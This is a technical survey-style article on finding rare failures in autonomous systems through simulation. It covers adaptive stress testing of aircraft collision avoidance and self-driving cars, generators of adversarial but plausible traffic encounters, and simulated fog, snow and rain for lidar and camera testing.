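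ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft climb or descend fast. In one encounter, two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories for both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened its advisories in the original direction, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no resolution advisory, and the aircraft passed safely.

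The same method can compare two versions of one system. It might have been a good way to test Waymo's August 2025 software release against the previous version, if the simulator included school buses.

### A car at a crosswalk

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The search controlled how the pedestrians accelerated and how much noise the car's sensors added to their measured positions and speeds. The researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning:

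| Situation | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian close to the lane | 4.9 million | 800,000 | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian farther back | 18,500 | 800,000 | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

The study multiplies its tree-search figures by 100, the number of runs it treats as necessary for a reliable result. The table gives the average for a single run, and on that basis deep learning was faster in two of the three situations and much slower in the easiest one. Deep learning got the better reward in all three.

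That reward, however, replaces the standard formula's log-likelihood with −log(1 + M) at each step, where M measures how far the disturbance is from its average. Five errors of one standard deviation lower the reward by 3.5 in total, while one error of five standard deviations lowers it by only 1.8. The reward therefore favors a single large error over a chain of small ones, the reverse of the standard ranking, so the collisions with the best reward are not necessarily the most likely.

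The pedestrian was to blame in two of the three collisions. In the other, the car did not respond to a pedestrian until the person had stepped into the road, a defect the designers could fix by making the car monitor the kerb. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of responsibility. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents a newer method that detects both errors by the system under test and errors in its environment. Telling the two apart would spare engineers from examining crashes that no software could have avoided.

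### A flight-planning computer

A flight management system calculates the path that an airliner's autopilot follows. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested part of a commercial system still in development. The search chose the winds and waypoints (the positions that define a route) for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A turn counted as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

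| Method, with 5,000 runs each | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling existing routes | 0 | None |
| Random sampling | 5 | Run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | Run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | Run 61 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure. It found more failures than random sampling did, but those failures were extremely unlikely.

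Once the search finds a failure, it keeps varying it to make it more likely, so many of the 4,394 failures differed only slightly and do not represent thousands of separate software bugs. A large share came from two identical waypoints in a row. An engineer would probably learn more from one less obvious case than from another thousand near-duplicates. In that case, two waypoints lay 486 feet apart, and the calculated turn continued about three nautical miles past its intended end.

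Researchers have since tried the method on many other systems. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) disturbs the camera images that a neural network uses for control. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* uses deep reinforcement learning to test the version of ACAS X for small drones. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) tests a learned system that keeps several aircraft apart. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to maritime systems.

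### Adding lost readings and lost messages

In the crosswalk study, the search could distort a sensor reading but not remove it. Adding sensor dropout takes one more variable, which the search sets at each step to decide whether the reading gets through. If the reading is lost, the simulator either gives the system under test nothing or repeats the last value to imitate a frozen sensor. If a reading goes missing with probability q, each loss adds log q to the reward and each reading that arrives adds log(1 − q). Lost radio messages can be modeled the same way.

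Whether losses come in bursts matters more than the choice of q. Suppose 1% of messages go missing independently. Five losses in a row then have a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, which subtracts 23 from the reward. If each loss instead gives the next message an 80% chance of going missing, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.4%, which subtracts only 5.5. The search will probably look for another way to cause a failure under the first model, but under the second it may find that a half-second outage at the wrong moment is the most likely way.

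The search can also give the wrong answer when it scores lost readings and sensor noise together. When a reading is lost, the simulator may draw no noise for it, so the log-likelihood has one term fewer. The size of that term depends on the units. For noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a perfect reading has a log-density of about +1.4 in metres but −5.5 in millimetres. In millimetres, removing a reading therefore raises the total by at least 5.5, while a 1% chance of loss lowers it by only 4.6, so a dropped reading would improve the score even if it did nothing to cause a failure. Engineers can prevent this by scoring each error relative to the most likely one, so that a perfect reading always scores zero.

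*AgentComm-Bench* (2026) drops messages, delays them and cuts bandwidth in groups of cooperating simulated agents. It sets the severity of these faults in advance and does not search for the most likely failure. In a navigation task, success fell from 96.7% to 3.6% when bandwidth dropped to zero, because the agents lost their assigned waypoints and wandered at random. Sending messages redundantly let them keep following their waypoints even when 80% of packets were lost. When message content was corrupted in a perception task, agents that did not communicate did best. A likelihood-guided search could build on such tests by finding the few seconds in which a short outage does the most harm.

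### Finding the same failure again and again

The flight-planning study produced duplicates because the method looks for the single most likely failure. Lipkis and Agogino point out in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that, with enough training, the best results all become small variations of that failure. Each tree search also applies to only one starting situation. Engineers can repeat the search from many starting points, as in the ACAS X study, but each search begins without anything learned from the others.

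Lipkis and Agogino instead train a neural network to choose disturbances from any starting point. They tested it on a small simulated aircraft that drifts sideways in gusts as it lands and fails if it touches down too far to the left or right. After 25,000 training runs, one network had learned both kinds of failure. It could also produce new examples without further searching, which helped the researchers estimate the overall failure probability. However, the network learns only the more likely failure from each starting point, so it would miss a second failure that is less likely from every starting point.

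*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) makes variety an explicit goal. Its method uses many tests on a simulator or a related system to choose a few tests on the real target, where each test takes more resources. It favours situations that are both realistic and different from those already covered. In driving and robotics tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. This gain is smaller than the flight-planning study's 4,394 to 5, but probably more useful if the failures really are different.

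### When the assumed likelihoods are wrong

The search finds the most likely failure according to the engineers' model, which may be wrong. The standard formula assumes that disturbances at different moments are independent. Suppose an altimeter reads one standard deviation too low for 50 seconds. If the model draws a new error every second, these readings subtract 25 from the reward, which means their probability density is about 70 billion times lower than that of perfect readings. If the model draws one error for the whole flight, the same readings subtract only 0.5. A steady bias is common in real altimeters, but a search with the first model would almost never choose it. Lipkis and Agogino warn that neglecting even a small correlation between steps can make a real failure impossible to find.

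A search also cannot find failures caused by a disturbance that its simulation leaves out. The ACAS X search could not have found a failure that began with a faulty altimeter, because its simulated sensors were perfect.

The likelihoods from the search are also easy to misread because they are probability densities, not probabilities. The altitude-crossing failure in the ACAS X study has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which doesn't mean that the failure is that improbable. Density depends on the units. If a simulator draws one gust speed a second for 50 seconds, changing from metres per second to feet per second divides the density of every run by about 10²⁶ without making any run less likely. Density also doesn't account for how many similar sequences would end in the same failure.

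The best remedy is to fit the model to recorded behaviour, as in the radar model of pilots and the learned traffic models of drivers. Engineers can also repeat the search with different assumptions. If a failure remains among the most likely with both independent and persistent errors, it deserves attention whichever model is right.

### When the reward misdirects the search

Changing the units of the miss distance can also spoil the search. In the table of four invented runs, measuring distance in nautical miles would reduce the distance penalty for the ordinary flying run from 3,000 to about 0.5. That run would then score about −2.5, better than the others, and the search would choose it instead of a near mid-air collision. A large enough failure bonus prevents this.

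Moss and colleagues multiplied the score of a failed run by 100 to steer the search toward severe failures. But scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by 100 lowers it. If the log-likelihood is −200, a discrepancy of 20 feet scores about −13,100 under their formula, while a run that only just avoids failure scores about −200. Any discrepancy between 10 and about 70 feet would then score lower than no failure. The search still found thousands of severe failures, but it may have passed over mild ones that were more likely.

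For some systems, nobody knows how to measure the distance to a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that without such a measure, a program rewarded for likely disturbances may choose only ordinary ones and never reach a failure. They used go-explore, an algorithm that remembers promising situations, returns to them and explores further from there. It found collisions at a simulated crosswalk without using the distance between car and pedestrian, in cases where other reinforcement-learning methods found none.

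A search can also start from a failure that someone has already found. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) uses the backward algorithm, which starts training near the end of a known failure and gradually moves the starting point earlier. That failure can come from a less detailed simulator that needs less computing. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) guides the search with situations that specialists consider dangerous. This can greatly reduce the computing needed, but Lipkis and Agogino object that a search steered towards expected failures may miss unexpected ones. It would be sensible to run some searches with expert guidance and some without.

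None of these remedies can prove that a system is safe. In the ACAS X study, the search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Either none was possible from those starting positions or the program stopped too soon, and engineers can't tell which from the result. They also can't assume that a system that survives the hardest cases will handle easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that, for eight driving autopilots, passing a more critical test did not guarantee passing a less critical one.

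## How are dangerous but believable encounters generated?

An interaction generator is a program that controls the other road users or aircraft in a simulation. If it is designed only to cause crashes, it soon makes another driver ram the car under test, so it also has to keep the encounter plausible.

### Balancing danger and plausibility

Let F measure how dangerous an encounter is and P how plausible it is, for example its log-likelihood under a model of real traffic. Engineers can put both into one score and have the program maximise

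F + wP,

where w is a weight. Adaptive stress testing works this way when it adds log-likelihoods to a term for failure. Alternatively, the program can maximise F alone, subject to

P ≥ ε,

where ε is the lowest plausibility the engineers will accept. Three invented encounters show the difference:

| Encounter | F | P | Score, w = 0.1 | Score, w = 0.3 | Score, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver rams the car | 10 | −30 | 7 | 1 | −20 |
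| Tight cut-in | 7 | −12 | 5.8 | 3.4 | −5 |
| Ordinary lane change | 1 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1 |

The smallest weight selects the ramming, the largest selects the ordinary lane change, and only the middle one selects the cut-in, which is the useful test. A limit of P ≥ −15 also selects the cut-in, but someone still has to choose the limit. Finding good weights can take a lot of work. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 480 runs to tune the weights of a comparison method, and a new type of encounter would need another search.

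### Adjusting recorded traffic

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, an influential early method that changes real traffic scenarios until the tested car crashes. STRIVE first trains a neural network on the nuScenes recordings. The network represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and converts it into a path a car could physically drive. It also estimates how likely each latent vector is, given the road and the traffic so far.

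STRIVE gradually changes these vectors to bring another vehicle closer to the tested car, and penalizes unlikely vectors. It relaxes the penalty for whichever vehicle is closest to causing a crash. Without this, the search had trouble producing collisions, because the recordings contain no collisions and so the network assigns them all a very low probability.

A simple rule-based planner collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before the changes. STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard as those from a method that adjusts one attacker's acceleration directly, without a learned traffic model. An escape for the tested car could be found in 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes, compared with 73.4% of the other method's.

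Many of the crashes exposed the planner's inability to change lanes. Retuning the planner on ordinary and altered scenes together reduced its collision rate in new altered scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. At those rates, retuning reduces collisions overall only if more than about 7.5% of all scenes are as dangerous as the altered ones, which is far more than any real driver meets. Rempe and colleagues avoided the increase in ordinary scenes by giving the planner a separate set of parameters for dangerous situations.

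### Training an adversary

Reinforcement learning can train an adversarial driver that reacts to the tested car. In Ruan, Wang and colleagues' *ScenePilot* (2026), this driver receives two scores at every step. One estimates the risk that the tested car will crash. The other, σ, falls below zero when neither braking nor steering could prevent a collision. Training maximises the total risk while keeping the total of σ above a limit.

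ScenePilot checks σ at each step because a limit on the total could allow a few impossible moments among many harmless ones. If σ is too low or will be at the next step, the adversary learns to give the tested car more room. Otherwise, it learns to increase the risk.

ScenePilot generated encounters for eight traffic situations in SafeBench, a set of simulated driving tests. On average, three driving controllers crashed in 89.3% of these encounters, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best of seven other generators. But these controllers are very simple. They receive only the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turn and whether a vehicle is in front.

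A further experiment with 100 unprotected left turns included more capable systems. It compared ScenePilot with KING, an older generator:

| Tested driving system | Crashes with KING | Crashes with ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot of the CARLA simulator | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV, a learned planner | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser, which uses raw sensor data | 4% | 16% |
| CARLA's rule-based agent | 77% | 77% |
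| The three simple controllers, averaged | 59% | 75% |

ScenePilot still does better overall, but a crash rate near 90% says more about the weak controllers than about the generator.

Training on its encounters also cut one controller's crash rate in held-out dangerous scenes from 85.4% to 7.2%. Training on ChatScene's encounters instead cut the rate to 13.4%. Because all the held-out scenes were dangerous, these figures don't show whether ordinary driving got worse, as it did when Rempe and colleagues retuned their planner.

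### Choosing from a short list of likely moves

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from language models, which generate text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. SaFeR's vocabulary consists of 3,969 possible moves, called motion tokens, each combining one of 63 accelerations with one of 63 rates of turn.

A base model trained on Waymo's recordings of real traffic assigns each token a probability, given the map and how nearby vehicles have moved. An ordinary traffic simulation would draw the next move from these probabilities. SaFeR resamples the moves of one selected vehicle instead, twice a second:

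1. It keeps the 20 tokens that the base model considers most likely and discards the rest.
2. It calculates where each of the 20 would put the vehicle next.
3. A separate neural network estimates whether the tested car could still escape from each of these positions.
4. Among the tokens that leave an escape, SaFeR picks the one that brings the two vehicles closest together. If none does, it picks the one that the network rates as nearest to leaving an escape.

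The number of tokens it keeps has a large effect. The table gives results on 1,000 scenes from Waymo's data. In the collision test, the tested car replays its recorded path. The solution rate comes from a second test, in which a planner that reacts to traffic tries to avoid the crash.

| Tokens kept | Collision rate | Solution rate | Difference from recorded speeds (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
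| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Going from 10 tokens to 20 makes the attacker far more effective and hardly less natural, but a further increase to 50 adds few collisions and makes the speeds much less realistic.

ADV-BMT, a rival generator, had a higher collision rate of 91.5% but a solution rate of only 32.4%. SaFeR without its escape check had a collision rate of 82.7% and a solution rate of 52.7%. The check therefore lowers the collision rate only slightly while removing many encounters that the planner could not escape.

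However, an encounter made up only of likely moves can still be unlikely. If every move SaFeR selects is a tenth as likely as the base model's most likely move, then after eight seconds, or 16 moves, the whole sequence is 10¹⁶ times less likely than one made up of the most likely moves. Realistic speeds are also limited evidence that an encounter is believable, since a driver can turn across oncoming traffic at a normal speed.

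### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, such as recorded vehicle paths. To create a new path, it starts with random noise and cleans it up over many small steps. Engineers can steer the result by adding a push to each step:

xₖ₋₁ = μ(xₖ) − σₖ² ∇J + σₖ z.

Here xₖ is the noisy path with k steps left, μ is the model's estimate of a slightly cleaner one, σₖ sets the size of the step (it is unrelated to ScenePilot's score), and z is fresh random noise. Engineers design the function J to be low when the path does what they want, and ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest. They can replace J without retraining the model.

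*End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective J that rewards the attacking vehicle for driving at a suitable speed, staying on the road and getting close to the tested car. The reward for getting close applies only once the two vehicles are near each other, so the attacker drives normally until then. Steering with J raised collisions with one rule-based driving system from 5.68 to 20.77 per kilometre. Even 5.68 is far above any rate in real traffic, which casts doubt on how natural the scenarios are without steering.

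An attacker that aims at the tested car's current position tends to cause sudden, unavoidable crashes. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) aims the attacker at where the tested car will be a little later, so that the attacker arrives first and the car has some warning. The paper tests two planners in 25 hand-picked scenes in which another vehicle cuts in and brakes. The score of the planner that did better in normal traffic dropped from 84.65 to 53.96 points, and the other's dropped from 80.49 to 67.29. Neither planner tried to steer around the attacker. The sample is small, but the result is a useful warning against choosing a planner by its score in ordinary traffic.

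Steering can also fail if a program optimises the attacker and the tested car together, because the term that keeps the tested car safe may push the attacker away and prevent the attack. The attacker may also follow the tested car's evasive move, which turns a cut-in into a pursuit.

Zeng and colleagues prevent both by planning the attack against a car that doesn't react, fixing the attacker's path, and only then planning the tested car's response. They state the conditions for each encounter in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for one second", and let each condition change only one vehicle's path. They adjust the paths after the diffusion model has finished, because its cleaning steps kept returning the vehicles towards normal driving.

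Of 400 attempts at cut-ins and sudden braking, 71% produced a valid encounter according to separate checking software, compared with 57% for the hand-tuned weighted score. When each condition could move any vehicle it mentioned, the rate fell to 1%. The method is much weaker for other manoeuvres, and at most 13% of attempts at turns across traffic produced a valid encounter.

### Searching through city traffic

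Most of these generators control one attacker. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (Li, Deng and Sun, 2026) places its attacker in simulated traffic on real streets from four accident-prone parts of Hong Kong. The program searches over the attacker's steering and acceleration, while surrounding vehicles respond according to a standard model of how drivers follow each other.

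The score rewards collisions, with a bonus for new kinds. It subtracts points for harsh acceleration, sharp turns, leaving the middle of the lane and giving others little time to react. These penalties don't rule out any manoeuvre, so a crash that earns enough points can still include an absurd one.

The tree search begins with the same rule as the ACAS X study, which adds a bonus for moves it has tried only a few times. Deeper in the tree, or once it has tried all the options often enough, it subtracts the bonus instead:

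Q − c × √(ln N / n).

In the earlier example of two seeds, adding the bonus favoured the seed with only five runs. Subtracting it gives that seed −446 and the seed with 60 runs −328, so the program now chooses the latter, which has the more reliable record.

The search caused a collision in 85% of its runs, compared with 75.6% without the penalties for unnatural driving. It also found more distinct collisions per run, about 428 instead of 381. Surprisingly, the penalties helped, probably because they steered the search towards hard braking, which often causes a crash in dense traffic. But the other vehicles all followed simple driving rules, so the 85% doesn't show how often the search would cause a collision with a robotaxi.

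### Could the car have avoided the crash?

Whether the tested car can avoid an obstacle depends on when it is allowed to start reacting. Suppose it is driving at 15 metres per second (34 mph), can brake at 7.5 m/s², and has no room to steer. If it brakes the instant an obstacle appears, it stops in 15 metres. With a delay of 0.6 seconds, it needs 24 metres. An obstacle that appears 20 metres ahead is therefore avoidable without the delay but not with it. A program that plans the escape knowing the whole encounter in advance can make even more encounters seem avoidable, by slowing the car before the obstacle appears.

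| Method | How it checks for an escape | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | Searches for a safe path for the tested car while the attack stays the same | The path may react before the attack begins |
| ScenePilot | Calculates whether full braking and steering could still prevent contact | Assumes an instant reaction |
| SaFeR | Uses a neural network during the encounter and a reactive planner afterwards | The network may be wrong, and another planner might have escaped |
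| Zeng and colleagues | Look for a safe path that stays unchanged until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes visible | The path is planned with the attacker's later moves known |
| Li, Deng and Sun | No separate check, only penalties | Some crashes may be unavoidable |

Zeng and colleagues addressed the weakness in their method by adding a simpler test, in which the car keeps to its original path until the 0.6 seconds are over and then just brakes in its lane. The car avoided a collision in all 284 valid encounters. The hardest braking it needed was 2.0 m/s², far less than an emergency stop, so the encounters are fair but rather mild.

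SaFeR's solution rate is harder to interpret. The planner that tries to escape also supplied a third of the data for the network that predicts whether an escape exists, so their results are likely to agree more often than those of independent systems. A high rate also means that this planner seldom crashed. Engineers looking for its weaknesses would be more interested in the 13.5% of encounters it failed to solve, and would need another way to tell which of those were avoidable.

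### Why a replayed car crashes more often

Many experiments test a car that replays its recorded path, because replay takes little computing and gives every generator the same target. Such a car can't brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and the generator can use its exact future path. Rempe and colleagues' generator caused collisions in 43.7% of scenes with a replayed car, compared with 27.4% with a planner that reacted.

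A small reaction can make an attack fail. If a car brakes at a gentle 2 m/s² for two seconds, it ends up four metres (about the length of a small car) behind its recorded position. An attacker that follows a fixed path to that position may then pass safely in front of the car.

Replay can also make a good driving system look worse than it is. If the tested car brakes for the attacker while the vehicle behind it follows a recording, that vehicle keeps going and hits the tested car, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. A realistic test therefore needs both the tested car and the surrounding traffic to react.

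Reactive attackers have the opposite problem, because they can keep correcting their course and chase a car that has already responded correctly. Limits that keep behavior plausible therefore matter more for them than for attackers that follow a fixed path.

Training seems to benefit when the generator targets the particular planner engineers want to improve. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a method that does this with realistic camera images. Training two planners on just 50 such scenes each roughly halved their collision rates in reactive tests.

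### How aircraft encounter models work

Aviation researchers have generated encounters since the 1980s, when they needed them to test TCAS. They mainly aim to reproduce how aircraft really meet rather than find the worst case. They fit a statistical encounter model to radar recordings and sample large numbers of encounters from it.

Such a model often consists of two Bayesian networks, as the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains. A Bayesian network lists a set of variables and gives the probabilities of each one's values, depending on the values of certain others. For example, the probability that an aircraft is climbing may depend on its altitude and the type of airspace. Engineers produce an encounter as follows:

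1. They draw the starting state of both aircraft from the first network, including their positions, speeds and rates of climb.
2. They use the second network to draw how each aircraft turns, climbs or changes speed in the next time step, given what it is doing now.
3. The simulator moves both aircraft, and step 2 repeats until they have passed each other.
4. They run the same encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system and compare the results.

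The second network makes manoeuvres persist over time. Suppose an aircraft in level flight has a 2% chance each second of starting a climb or descent, and a climbing aircraft has a 95% chance each second of continuing to climb. A climb then lasts 20 seconds on average. The chance that an aircraft stays level for 40 seconds is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, and the chance that two independent aircraft both do so is about 20%.

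The paths of two real aircraft are often not independent, because a controller may have told one or both to turn. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore uses a correlated model when both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. It uses an uncorrelated model when one has no transponder, or when both are flying by sight and using the standard transponder code for such flights. The laboratory has also built nine models for ultralights, gliders, balloons and airships (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2009).

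The correlated model, which Lee and colleagues used in the ACAS X study, is based on nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States, according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022).

### Where the radar data run out

A model of this kind can only reproduce patterns that its design allows it to learn. The older models include the airspace around airports, but they don't explicitly represent its structure, such as a line of aircraft descending to one runway. They would probably rarely place a helicopter just below the approach to runway 33 in Washington, although helicopters and aeroplanes often came close to each other near that airport. Researchers have since begun to model landings and take-offs separately.

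Encounters also need to suit the system being tested. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) points out that encounters designed to trigger a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre may be unsuitable for testing a system that should keep aircraft much farther apart. Tests of such a system have to begin earlier because it has to act sooner.

It is harder to generate encounters for drone corridors, which are air lanes reserved for drones, because there is little or no traffic to record. Researchers can partly fill the gap with other information, such as maps of the infrastructure that drones might inspect. In *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling*, Weinert, Edwards and colleagues (2024) build flight models for small drones from open-source data.

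Plausible paths for single drones are not enough to model a corridor, however. If engineers sample two paths independently, the drones may meet at almost any angle, whereas in a corridor most drones would follow one another, and a drone that slowed down would affect all those behind it. A model of two aircraft also leaves out the domino effect, in which one avoidance manoeuvre forces the next.

Engineers can instead write rules for how corridor traffic should behave and simulate traffic that follows them, but the simulated collision rate will depend on those rules. Until there are real flights to compare with, engineers should repeat the test with several sets of rules. If a new avoidance system reduces collisions under only one set, they have little reason to expect the same benefit in a real corridor.

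## How is rare and severe weather generated for testing?

To test a driving system in a snowstorm, engineers have to generate the storm, deciding how hard it snows, where and for how long. They also have to work out its effect on the sensors, such as which lidar pulses hit snowflakes, and on the vehicle's motion, such as how much grip the tyres lose. Many weather generators do only one or two of these three separate tasks.

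Leaving one out can make a dangerous situation look safe. Suppose snow keeps a car from detecting a stopped lorry until it is 50 metres away. The car's braking distance is

v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and μ is the grip, roughly 0.8 on a dry road and 0.2 on packed snow. At 40 mph the car needs 20 metres to stop on the dry road and 82 metres on the snow. A simulator that distorts the lidar data but keeps the dry-road grip would show the car stopping with 30 metres to spare. A real car would hit the lorry at about 25 mph, even if it braked at once.

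### How fog weakens a lidar echo

Fog droplets scatter and absorb part of each lidar pulse on the way to an object and again on the way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, calculate the strength of the returning light as

strength in fog = strength in clear air × e^(−2αR),

where R is the distance to the object and α measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its strength, so α is about 3 divided by the visibility. For a visibility of 50 metres, α is 0.06 per metre. An echo from an object 50 metres away then keeps

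e^(−2 × 0.06 × 50) = e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025,

or about 0.25% of its clear-air strength. This is 5% of 5%, because the pulse crosses 50 metres of fog twice.

| Visibility | Object at 25 m | Object at 50 m | Object at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 150 m | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 100 m | 22% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |

The droplets also send some light straight back, which can create points where there is no object. Hahner and colleagues add both effects to lidar recordings from clear days. For each recorded point, their program weakens the real echo, calculates the echo from the fog in front of the object, and keeps whichever is stronger. If the fog's echo is stronger, the point moves to a false position closer to the car.

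This explains a pattern in real fog recordings. On a road with a hill on one side and open land on the other, the false points appear only on the open side, because the hill returns a stronger echo than the fog. The simulation reproduces this pattern. Its formula assumes perfectly even fog, which would put all the false points on a circle around the sensor, so the program shifts each one by a random amount.

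For cameras, the usual formula mixes the colour of each pixel with the grey of the fog:

pixel in fog = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e^(−αR).

The camera formula has no factor of two because daylight already illuminates the object and only has to travel one way to the camera. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, an object 50 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast. A good lidar can pick out a very weak echo, so this doesn't mean a camera outperforms lidar by a factor of 20. The camera formula assumes even daylight and works badly at night, when headlights and street lamps produce bright halos.

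### Snowflakes, raindrops and wet roads

Snowflakes are much larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so one lidar pulse may hit several and the next may hit none. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) simulates individual flakes at random positions around the sensor, with their number and size depending on the snowfall rate, and calculates how much of each beam every flake blocks. A flake close to the sensor can return a stronger echo than a car behind it, so the lidar detects the flake instead of the car.

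Snow often leaves the road wet, and a thin film of water reflects a lidar pulse forwards like a mirror instead of back to the sensor. To simulate this, Hahner and colleagues remove road points whose echo would be too weak to detect. In the real recordings they examined, wet roads were the main reason road points were missing.

Rain adds streaks to a camera image, and distant drops merge into a haze much like fog. Drops on the lens are harder to simulate because each one bends the light and may stay in place for many seconds.

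### How close is simulated weather to the real thing?

One way to check such a simulation is to train a network on its output and test the network in real bad weather. Both simulation studies did this with *Seeing Through Fog*, a collection of recordings made in fog, snow and clear conditions. The table gives the average precision of PV-RCNN, a widely used network for lidar data, in detecting cars.

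| Real weather in the test | Trained on clear weather only | Trained with simulated weather added | Clear-weather network on clear days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 46.0% | 47.4% | 77.1% |
| Heavy snow | 39.7% | 41.8% | 45.4% |

The two studies used different rules for counting a detection as correct, so the rows are not comparable. Within each row, simulated weather helps slightly. Other networks gained between 1.0 and 4.6 points in fog and between 0.5 and 1.5 in snow. The remaining gap in fog may not be due to flaws in the simulation, because training cannot recover an echo that never reached the sensor.

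The snow study also tested training on simulations with the wrong physics. Training PV-RCNN on simulated fog lowered its score in real heavy snow from 39.7% to 38.2%. Training it with an older snow model, from the program LISA, lowered the score to 39.2%. That model weakens every point according to its distance, instead of only the points whose beams hit a snowflake. These differences are small, but they suggest that a generic "bad weather" effect is a poor substitute for accurately simulating the specific kind of weather.

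Two fogs with the same visibility can contain droplets of different sizes, which scatter laser light differently. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares fog simulated from visibility alone with fog simulated from measured droplet sizes. In thick advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface, detection accuracy for cars was about 10% lower with the measured sizes. In moderate fog the two methods gave similar results. Using visibility alone therefore overestimates accuracy in thick advection fog, the condition that matters most for rare failures.

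Errors of this kind can spread because researchers reuse each other's weather models. *Robo3D* (2023), a benchmark that scores how well lidar networks cope with damaged data, takes its snow and wet-road effects from Hahner and colleagues. A network that scores well on it can handle their simulated snow but may not be able to handle a real blizzard.

### Searching for the worst plausible rain

Adding average rain to a recording seldom reveals the moment when rain does the most harm. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) searches for such moments with adaptive stress testing, using the same kind of tree search over random seeds that found the failures in ACAS X. The search aims to make the car's software misjudge the traffic around it, rather than to make the car crash.

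The researchers started with 123 clear-weather scenes from nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. The system under test used one network to detect objects in the lidar data, a tracker to follow them over time, and another network to predict their paths. They simulated rain with LISA, which takes a rainfall rate and a random seed, then removes some lidar points, shifts others and adds false echoes from drops. They modified LISA to output the probability of each random change.

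Tracking failed if the software lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than two metres. Prediction failed if even the best of the five most confident predictions ended more than 15 metres from where the vehicle went. Failures that also happened without rain did not count. The search and the random sampling each had up to 2,000 tries per scene.

| Method | Scenes with a failure, rain of 20–40 mm per hour | Scenes with a failure, rain of 5–15 mm per hour |
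|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Search | 51.2% | 31.7% |

All these failures were in tracking, because the software usually lost track of a vehicle before it could mispredict the vehicle's path. When the researchers counted only prediction failures at the lower rainfall rates, the search found them in 29.3% of scenes and random sampling found them in 21.9%. In one such failure, the car was waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle on its left began to drive straight ahead. The rain made that vehicle seem to be turning right, in front of the waiting car. In moving traffic, a mistake like this could cause needless hard braking.

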